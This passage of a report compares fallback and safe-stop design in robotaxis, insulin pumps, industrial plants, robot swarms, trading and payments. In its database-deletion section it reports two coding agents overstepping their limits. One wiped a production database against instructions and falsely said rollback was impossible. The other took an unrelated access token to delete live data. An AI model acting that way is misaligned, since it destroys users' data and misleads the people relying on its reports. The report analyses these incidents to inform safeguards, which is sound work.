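The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, while the remote staff needed up to five seconds to connect. Koopman therefore recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. On a city street this seems clearly right, since it delays other drivers by only a few seconds and lets a human look. It is less clear that waiting is better on a motorway, where a stationary car may be hit from behind at high speed. Waiting also helps only if the staff have the authority to keep the car still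 and use it.

He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of the way so quickly. The incentive is clear, since cities complain about every blocked street, while Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur only once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise then responded much more slowly than the car had. Its remote staff could see and hear the dragging almost at once, yet the company rated the collision as minor after 20 minutes and as major only after two hours. More than six hours passed before anyone stated clearly in an internal message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. A bystander called the emergency services.

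Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems and changed it so that the car would have stayed still. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the company never regained its permit to operate cars without a human driver.

### Right for one car, wrong for a fleet

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 showed the limits of making every car stop and ask for help whenever it is unsure, one possible response to the Cruise collision. A substation fire cut off power to roughly 30 percent of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but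 that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops, and one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and stalled cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

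Each stop may have been reasonable for the individual car. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Such a backlog can build quickly, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a fleet of 200 shuttles has five remote assistants, who each need a minute per request. On a normal day each shuttle asks for help once every four hours. That makes fewer than one request a minute, and the assistants can answer five. During a power cut, each shuttle asks again after 15 minutes of driving. The assistants still answer only five requests a minute, so it takes them 40 minutes to answer one from every shuttle:

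200 / 5 = 40 minutes, of which each shuttle drives for 15 and waits for 25

On average, 125 of the 200 shuttles are therefore standing still. With ten assistants, the number would fall to 50. Doubling the driving time between requests to 30 minutes would have the same effect as doubling the staff. In real traffic, more shuttles would be standing still in both cases, because stopped vehicles hold up others. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff should therefore first free the car at the front of a line of blocked cars, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

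Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could make all the cars request help for a reason nobody has programmed them to handle. Smith also raises the possibility that a power cut could disable the mobile network, so that no request would get through. The operator therefore also needs a rule for the whole fleet. For example, the dispatch program could stop assigning new trips once requests wait longer than two minutes, and send idle vehicles to parking spaces away from main roads while they can still drive there without help. Waymo did eventually pause its service and have its cars pull over and return to their depots in waves.

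Waymo has published little that would let outsiders judge its preparations. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a company representative told a state regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. At a city hearing in March, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it has per car or how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

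On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a report on a popular news site that relays statements by the traffic police, says that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear when the report appeared, but a common-cause failure is likely because all the cars belonged to one company.

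Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that some Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026. An electric car that stops and waits still uses power for its computers and air conditioning, so if it waits too long, it can no longer drive away when told to.

### What the rules now require of driverless cars

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that deal with stopped cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists two deadlines. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and when officials close off an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These fleet-level deadlines are long enough for people to take part in the response.

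The California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operating hours. Previously, it could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars kept blocking streets in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are safe, which must cover operations as well as hardware and software.

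Manufacturers must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition and report every "vehicle immobilization". They must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several cars of the same make were immobilised at the same time. But a stop counts only if it happens in an active lane and the car can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. This definition would probably have covered the 63 retrievals during the power cut but few of the nearly 1,600 stops, because most cars presumably moved on once remote staff had confirmed that they could. A regulator that wants early warning of the next backlog would need to count the shorter stops as well.

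A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, must monitor and report performance on the road, and must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. It is less certain how fully the rules cover unsafe stopping places. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a drafting proposal from April, argued that the text did not require a report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. Under a separate proposal on interpreting the rules, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), systems would have to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Neither document is adopted law, but together they show that a rule about stopping may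 not cover whether the car stops somewhere safe.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a control program and a pump. The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes, and the program adjusts the dose.

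How quickly an insulin pump error causes harm depends on whether the pump delivers too much or too little. Too much insulin can cause seizures and unconsciousness within an hour or two, and it cannot be removed from the body. Too little insulin causes harm more slowly. The body starts to break down fat and produces acids, which can lead to life-threatening ketoacidosis within several hours. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so the body has no reserve when delivery stops.

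Zero is therefore not a safe dose. When the program loses its sensor, the usual fallback is the basal rate, a background dose that the patient and her doctor have set in advance. Suppose her basal rate is 0.8 units an hour, but the program is giving 1.6 because her glucose is high when the sensor fails at midnight. Over the next six hours, the three possible responses would deliver:

| Response | Insulin in six hours | Difference from the basal dose |
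|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last command | 9.6 units | 4.8 units too many |
| Stop the pump | 0 | 4.8 units too few |
| Return to the basal rate | 4.8 units | None |

If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, the surplus from repeating the last command would lower it by 12. A healthy level is only around 5. The basal rate avoids both extremes, but it doesn't respond to meals or exercise, and it may still be too much for a patient whose glucose is already low. Using the basal rate gives her time to check her blood with a finger-prick test and take over. Systems usually bridge short gaps before switching to it, often for about 20 minutes, because a sensor may lose contact when the patient rolls over in bed.

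This fallback works only if the system detects that it has lost the sensor. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published an alert that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could report falsely low glucose for long periods. Abbott had by then received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide. These reports do not establish the cause, and many of the patients may have been injecting insulin by hand. But false low readings are dangerous in an automated system too. The program reduces insulin for a patient who needs more of it, and the fallback never starts because the sensor appears to be working. The program could compare the reading with the glucose level predicted from recent doses. Meals and exercise make that prediction much less precise than a prediction of a shuttle's distance to a parked car, so a finger-prick test is the better check.

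A component that nobody considers critical can also cause a fault. In 2024 the FDA gave its most serious classification to a recall of an iPhone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra radio traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries. A pump without power cannot deliver even a preset dose, so the last fallback is an insulin pen or syringe that the patient keeps within reach.

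At night, the only person who can intervene is usually the patient or a relative, and both may be asleep. Alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones, is therefore a safety problem at home as well as in control rooms. Suppose the system raises three needless alarms a night and a necessary one every tenth night. Only one alarm in 31 is then necessary, and a patient who silences her phone to sleep also silences that one.

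The pump can reduce needless alarms by cutting the dose first and sounding the alarm only if glucose is still falling 15 minutes later. This might remove 25 of the 30 needless alarms in ten nights, and one in six of the remaining alarms would then be necessary. It also delays the warning by 15 minutes, so a dangerously low reading should still trigger an alarm at once. The alarm itself also needs testing. In 2025 Dexcom recalled glucose receivers whose loudspeakers could fail, so a patient could sleep through a low that the sensor had correctly detected.

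American rules classify the sensor, the pump and the control program as separate devices so that patients can combine products from different companies. A pump that takes commands from another company's controller must keep treatment safe when communication is lost and when it resumes. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. An FDA regulation that took effect in February 2026 aligns the agency's quality management requirements for manufacturers with the international standard ISO 13485, but it does not set a fallback dose.

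### Independent safety systems in industrial plant

A fuel depot can keep the level in a petrol tank within limits with an ordinary controller, which reads a gauge and closes a valve. Plants that handle dangerous materials add a separate safety system with its own sensor, logic and valve, used only to stop the process when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. This resembles runtime assurance, but the separation goes further because the two systems ideally share no equipment. IEC 61511 is the main international standard for these safety systems in the process industry.

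The value of this separation is easy to calculate. Suppose the controller lets a tank overfill once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond in one case out of 100. If the two are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both use the same gauge, and a stuck gauge causes a fifth of the controller's failures. In those cases the safety system is blind as well:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0208 overflows a year

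That is one in about 48 years. Sharing one inexpensive gauge has made an overflow about 20 times as likely.

A separate system also has to work when it is needed. At the Buncefield depot north of London in December 2005, a tank's gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in, and the controller showed a constant level for about three hours. An independent switch should have cut off the flow, but it was inoperative because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The official investigation found that the staff who used the switch had not understood what the padlock was for.

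Regular tests limit how long such a hidden fault can last. If a switch fails silently once in 50 years on average and the depot tests it every year, the switch will be out of order about 1 percent of the time. Testing every five years raises this to about 5 percent.

The risk of attack is another reason to keep the systems separate. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant placed malicious software, later named Triton, in the controllers of its safety system, which they could reach over the plant's network. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the process down, which exposed the intrusion. If the attack had worked as intended, the plant would have lost its last automatic protection without its operators knowing.

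A plant fault can cause harm in less than a second, as with a turbine spinning too fast, or over hours, as with a tank slowly filling. Operators can deal with the slow cases if they have a reliable measurement, but the safety system alone must handle the fast ones.

An unnecessary trip, or shutdown by the safety system, is expensive. Suppose a reactor has three pressure sensors, each of which gives a false high reading once in ten years, and a trip costs 400,000 in lost production. If any one sensor can trip the reactor, false readings will cause about 0.3 trips a year, at an average annual cost of 120,000. If two of the three must agree and staff repair a faulty sensor within a day, independent false readings will trip the reactor only about once in 6,000 years. Faults that affect all three sensors, such as a wrong calibration, would be far more frequent.

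Needless trips can create safety risks as well as financial losses. Restarting a plant takes it through unusual temperatures and pressures, and staff who have seen many needless trips may be tempted to bypass the sensor that causes them. Under IEC 61511, designers therefore specify the highest acceptable rate of needless trips for each safety function.

### When a power station protects itself

Power stations have the same conflict between the individual and the group as robotaxis. A generator protects its equipment by disconnecting from the grid when the voltage leaves a safe range. On 28 April 2025 the voltage in Spain rose, and generators began to disconnect. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further without them and more generators disconnected. This cascade blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal within about half a minute. A human operator can do very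 little in that time, so each generator's protection settings have to take the whole grid into account in advance.

In July 2025, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a standard that requires large wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected through defined disturbances in voltage and frequency. Staying connected puts some additional stress on the equipment but makes the grid more stable. A city could in principle set a similar requirement for a robotaxi fleet, such as allowing no more than a few cars to wait for help on the same street.

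The most relevant official guidance on AI in such plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to consider whether they need AI for the task, to keep humans involved in important decisions, and to make sure the process can continue safely when the AI fails. They also advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions.

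At a fuel depot, an LLM-based agent could thus propose a new filling schedule. An ordinary controller would reject any rate above a fixed maximum, and the safety system would still close the valve if the tank became too full. The agent should not be able to change the safety system's limits or bypass its sensors, even for maintenance. This guidance is voluntary and offers principles rather than test results, but it fits the older engineering well because an independent safety system doesn't depend on how capable or reliable the controller is.

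### The robot that holds back the group

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate without a central controller. A swarm of 50 can generally carry on after losing a few members if those members stop working completely, which is why researchers long expected swarms to be robust. Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini examined partial failures in *Safety in Numbers* (2006), a failure mode and effects analysis of a swarm whose robots had to stay within radio range of each other. They found that the most serious failure was a robot with broken motors and a working radio.

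This happens because the robots stay together by counting the neighbours they can hear and turning back when they lose contact with too many. A robot that fails completely sends nothing, so the others stop counting it and move on. But a robot that can't drive and still transmits looks like a healthy neighbour that has fallen behind, so the others keep turning back towards it and it anchors the swarm. Later experiments by Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Winfield, in which robots moved together towards a beacon, confirmed the problem.

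A larger swarm may be better able to pull away from a robot that has lost its motors while its radio still works, but it is also likely to contain more such robots. If each robot has a 1 percent chance per hour of failing this way, a group of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in an hour, and a group of 100 has about a 63 percent chance.

Anders Christensen, Rehan O'Grady and Marco Dorigo used a method inspired by fireflies to let robots detect faulty neighbours. The robots flash in unison, and the others presume that any robot that stops flashing is faulty. Like any heartbeat signal, this detects a robot that has stopped working entirely but misses one with broken motors and a working light, unless that robot checks its own motors and stops flashing when they fail.

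In a method by Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, robots observe how their neighbours move and treat behaviour that is rare in the group as suspect. They flag a robot that stands still while the others drive, but raise no alarm when the whole group stops to recharge. The method needs no list of known faults, although, like peer comparison among software agents, it relies on most of the group being healthy.

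In a third approach, by Alan Millard, Timmis and Winfield, a robot uses a simulator to predict where its neighbour should be and compares the prediction with the neighbour's actual position. This can reveal a fault even when most robots share it, provided that the simulator is accurate and does not contain the same mistake.

Once the other robots have identified the anchor, the remedy is to turn its partial failure into a complete one. They can ignore its position when they decide where to go, or the anchor can switch off the signal that marks it as a member of the group. In a warehouse, it should not go entirely silent, because the other robots still need to know where the obstacle is. If it has stopped in the only doorway, a person or another robot has to move it.

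How soon a fault causes harm depends on who is nearby. A warehouse robot approaching a worker has a second or less to stop, so it needs its own scanner and brakes and cannot wait for the group to vote. Supervisors have minutes or hours to respond when a group has only slowed down. A robot on the ground can usually stop safely where it is, but a drone has to land first.

The rules mainly concern the safety of people near the machines. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely. This protects workers from a moving robot but doesn't help a swarm waiting for a robot that has already stopped, so operators have to write that part of the response themselves.

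### The four domains compared

| | How long until harm? | What is the safe state? | Who can intervene in time? | What do rules require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road vehicles** | About a second for a pedestrian, minutes for a blocked ambulance | A stop in a safe place, which a fleet must not overcrowd | The car itself in a collision, remote staff in a traffic jam if there are enough of them | In California, reports of immobilised cars, an answer to first responders in 30 seconds and an order to leave emergency zones in two minutes |
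| **Insulin delivery** | An hour or two with too much insulin, several hours with too little | A preset background dose, for a limited time | The control program, then the patient or a relative if the alarm wakes them | In the United States, safe treatment when devices lose contact, and reports of injuries |
| **Industrial plant and power** | Less than a second to hours | Usually a shutdown, but a generator may have to stay connected to support the grid | The independent safety system, and operators only in slow cases | Under IEC 61511, independent protection and a limit on needless trips; for some US power plants, staying connected during disturbances |
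| **Robot teams** | A second or less for a nearby worker, minutes or hours for the group's task | Standing still on the ground, landing for a drone, and no longer counting as a member of the group | The robot itself near people, its neighbours or a supervisor otherwise | Protection of people nearby and, in the EU from 2027, a remote stop for autonomous mobile machines |

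## Financial markets, payments and software operations

Faults in these domains are usually easier to stop than faults in machines, because a trading program can stop within milliseconds without injuring anyone. A company can also often restore a deleted database from a copy. Dealing with the consequences is harder, because by then the firm may own shares it never wanted, or a stranger may have its money. The four questions about time to harm, the safe state, who can intervene and what the rules require have quite different answers here.

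### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August a fault in the router cost the firm more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

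| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a router function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that tells Power Peg when an order is complete, and doesn't retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system sends the first of 97 e-mails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled" |
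| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without end |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading |

Some orders carried a marker that determined which function the router used. Knight had reused Power Peg's old marker for the new code, so orders with that marker started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer received the count of shares already traded, so it kept trading. The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of almost 19,000 per order.

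The staff's first attempt at repair made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, presumably because it was the most recent change. This restored Power Peg on those servers, so incoming orders with the marker now started it on all eight servers instead of one. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the unwanted positions from growing, even if nobody knew the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do this.

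Knight also had some warning. The 97 e-mails went out before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. This account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

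An automatic limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Its unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the $2 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped it after about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its final positions. At the same rate, it would have lost about $7 million on positions of $100 million.

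Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing that system without asking whether others could also send wrong orders. An insurer would make the same mistake if it responded to a misdirected payment only by correcting one account number.

### Limits, stops and halts

The law already required the limit that Knight lacked. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders exceeding a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The broker must keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control" and review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must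 certify that they comply. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Limits and stops exist at several levels:

| Control | Who operates it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits for each order | The broker | Thousands of ordinary orders that together do harm |
| A capital limit for the whole firm | The broker | Losses that stay below the limit |
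| A stop function for one system or the whole firm | The broker | Positions the firm already holds |
| A pause in one share | The exchanges | Faults that move prices only a little |
| A halt of the whole market | The exchanges | Faults that don't move the whole market |

Knight limited the price of each order to within 9.5 percent of the best price on the market. The limit didn't apply to orders customers had placed before the opening, including the 212 orders, and it wouldn't have stopped a long series of orders at ordinary prices anyway. Knight also had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build one, but it had none for the router.

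The exchanges' trading halts protect the market more than the individual firm. Except late in the day, all US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close until the next day. They also pause trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, a system they introduced after the Knight failure. These halts give people time to think during a panic, but they also stop every firm that did nothing wrong from trading. A broker that relies on them to contain its own faulty agent will usually wait too long.

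### What a stop leaves behind

When Knight stopped the router, it owned $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, so it would have to buy them later. If the first group had then fallen by 1 percent and the second had risen by 1 percent, Knight would have lost another $66.5 million without sending any more orders.

Such a movement was likely because Knight's own trading had distorted the prices, and prices that one buyer has pushed up tend to fall back when that buyer stops buying. In 37 of the shares, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

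Knight couldn't reverse the trades either. A US share trade binds both sides as soon as the exchange executes it, even though the shares and money change hands later. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Cancelling more would have taken profits away from people who had traded in good faith, some of whom had probably already resold their shares.

A stop function that blocks every order would leave a trading firm unable to reduce the risk from positions it already holds. A better one cancels all open orders, rejects new orders that would increase the firm's exposure, and lets authorised traders reduce it. A trader or a simple program can do the selling, but the suspect agent should not. Whoever sells has to choose how fast, because selling within minutes pushes the price down, while selling over days leaves the firm exposed to other price movements.

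### What supervisors and banks say about AI agents

The market access rule applies in the same way to an old router and an agent that runs on a language model. FINRA, which regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, says the same of its own rules in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which sets out its concerns for 2026. The report names several risks of agents, including actions beyond the authority the user intended and chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve people, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA sets no limits or deadlines for agents.

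Banks seem to be going further on their own. Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had tightened control of their internal agents (*US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, Hindustan Times). They limit how long an agent may work and how much it may do, separate it from critical systems, and keep passwords and activity records out of its reach. Some are studying how to detect when an agent starts using an employee's credentials. One source said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut an agent down.

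The report's sources were unnamed and gave no results, so it shows more about what banks worry about than about what works. Still, limits on time and amount are the kind of control that Knight lacked, and they work even if nobody foresees the fault. Human approval suits a loan that takes days to process, but it is harder to apply to trading because nobody can approve each order when a router makes about 1,500 trades a second.

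### When a payment becomes final

A payments agent usually leaves more time for intervention than a trading router, but how much depends on where the money is. If the insurer's payment agent sends 1,500 to a stranger, the people who can stop or return the payment change as it moves:

| Where the payment is | Who can stop or return it |
|---|---|
| In the insurer's own queue | The insurer alone |
| At the insurer's bank, waiting for execution | The bank, if the insurer asks in time |
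| In the stranger's account | The stranger, or the stranger's bank if it has legal grounds |
| Withdrawn or sent on to another country | Perhaps nobody |

The insurer can change its own records at any time, but the money in the third row appears in the records of a different bank, which owes it to a different customer. The sender can only ask for a compensating action, such as a refund. This limit is useful because if senders could take payments back on their own, a garage could never safely hand over a repaired car after being paid.

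Instant payments leave very little time to stop a mistaken transfer. In the euro area, the money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, day and night. Banks there must also check before a transfer whether the recipient's name matches the account number. This can catch the error if the payment agent copies the wrong account number from a letter, but not if it pays the right person twice. With direct debits, a European customer can generally reclaim the money within eight weeks without giving a reason, so an agent that collects insurance premiums can't treat a payment as final when it arrives.

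An insurer that uses instant payments can give itself time to stop mistaken payments by holding transfers before it sends them. Suppose it makes 3,000 payments a day, a tenth of them to accounts it has never paid before. Each day of delay costs 2 per payment in telephone calls and complaints, and one payment of 1,500 goes to the wrong account every second day, an average loss of 750 a day. Holding every payment for a day would cost 6,000. Holding only the 300 to new accounts would cost 600, which is worthwhile if the insurer uses the day to confirm the account with the claimant and catches nearly every mistake.

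A selective hold doesn't stop a double payment to a garage the insurer has used for years, but that money is much easier to recover because the insurer can deduct it from the garage's next invoice. The insurer still needs its permanent cap on payments per minute, because a fault may also affect payments to known accounts.

Rules can limit how long a hold lasts or who may impose one. Under EU law, a motor insurer has three months to make a reasoned offer to an injured party or explain why it won't. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* notes that FINRA encourages brokers to place temporary holds on withdrawals when they suspect exploitation of a vulnerable client. This doesn't give a broker a general right to keep clients waiting because its own agent has malfunctioned.

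### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want. The agent deleted the production database, which held live data. SaaStr reports that it lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. It had also assumed that development and production used separate databases, but they shared one.

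The agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible. Fortune reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, describes a rollback that restores the code, the data and the agent's memory to the same moment. The episode is a strong argument for consulting the platform's staff or documentation about what can be recovered, rather than relying on the agent that caused the damage.

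Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, and announced that the company would separate the development and production databases. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent can't modify the production database. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them. If a user accidentally removes a whole production database, Replit can restore it within seven days.

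The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment and ran into a problem with its credentials.
2. It looked for another way in and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
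3. It used the token to tell PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume, which turned out to contain the production data.
4. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups stored with it disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Newer subscribers were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Restoring a database doesn't roll back other companies' records, so PocketOS had to compare its records with Stripe's by hand.

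Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when he didn't know whether the data could be recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had recovered all of it. Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway's process made it easy to create a token with more access than necessary. Crane's criticism is still partly right, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, such as managing web addresses.

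Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke, but an agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of the cause. An earlier incident better shows the underlying weakness, which was that the command was dangerous whether or not an agent ran it. Eleven days before, a Railway customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command, apparently without an agent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was permanent, although customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it.

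### What detection could have done

Crane had noticed the loss at PocketOS and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data had been gone since the ninth second, so detection was not the main problem. The table separates measures that could have prevented or undone the two deletions from those that could only have reported them.

| Measure | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
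| An alarm after the deletion | Recovery starts sooner | Recovery starts sooner |
| A check before each command | Could have blocked the command | Could have blocked it only if direct calls to Railway passed through the check |
| Restricted permissions | The agent can't change live data | The token can't delete anything |
| Delayed deletion | Staff can undo the deletion | Staff can undo the deletion |
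| Separate backups | Most of the data survives | Most of the data survives |

A very fast monitor might have detected that the PocketOS agent was using a token from an unrelated file, but it would have had to block the call within seconds, in effect acting as a permission system. Written instructions were an even weaker safeguard, since both agents had been told not to do what they did. This is why Crane calls such rules advisory and wants the hosting company to enforce the limits.

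Delaying deletion makes ordinary detection useful because it gives a human time to respond. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions by command would also take effect only after 48 hours, which raised the time to harm from nine seconds to two days. The delay has to be longer than somebody will take to notice the deletion. A missing production database is obvious at once, but a company that opens an old archive once a month needs a delay of more than a month, or a backup.

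The new delay protects only against the deletion of whole volumes, though Abdelwahab writes that it means this problem can't happen again. An agent with access to a database can still overwrite every price in it, and the delay wouldn't help because there would be no pending deletion to cancel. Replit's documentation similarly distinguishes recovering a removed database from restoring deleted rows.

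Only earlier copies help against such changes, and they must be out of the agent's reach. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes a case with no agent involved. A deletion at Google Cloud removed the pension fund UniSuper's data along with the copies Google kept in several places, but UniSuper had backups with another provider. FINRA's report recommends that brokers keep encrypted backups off their network and regularly test whether they can restore them. A company that makes such a copy every night can lose up to a day of work, compared with the three months that PocketOS first seemed to have lost.

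Few rules apply specifically to coding agents, but EU data protection law requires organisations to be able to restore personal data promptly after an incident and to report many breaches within 72 hours. Losing personal data can count as a breach even if nobody has stolen it, so a company may have to report a deletion by its own agent.

### When a fault looks like an attack

A security team looking only at the log could easily have mistaken the PocketOS agent for an attacker. It searched through files, found a key, used it for something its owner never intended and destroyed the backups. Conversely, an attacker who takes over a payment agent may send small transfers during office hours that look like the errors of a slightly unreliable program.

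Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents* reports that in October 2026 US banks found outside agents attempting transactions that customers hadn't authorised. Some customers had given the agents their passwords, so the logins were genuine. Gândul's *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI în conturile clienților* reports that one bank executive found it hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had acted on its own. Most banks have moved or are moving towards letting such agents read account data but not carry out transactions. This removes most of the danger without requiring the bank to determine whether the customer authorised the agent.

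Uncertainty about the cause affects whether to correct an agent or cut it off. If the payment agent has a simple fault, an employee can correct its instructions in a few minutes and let it continue. But if an intruder controls it, a correction achieves nothing and warns the intruder, who may delete logs or copy more passwords. Suppose cutting the agent off costs the insurer 5,000 whatever the cause, a correction costs almost nothing and fixes a fault, and leaving an intruder in place costs 500,000. Cutting off is then cheaper if the probability of an intrusion is above:

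5,000 / 500,000 = 1 percent

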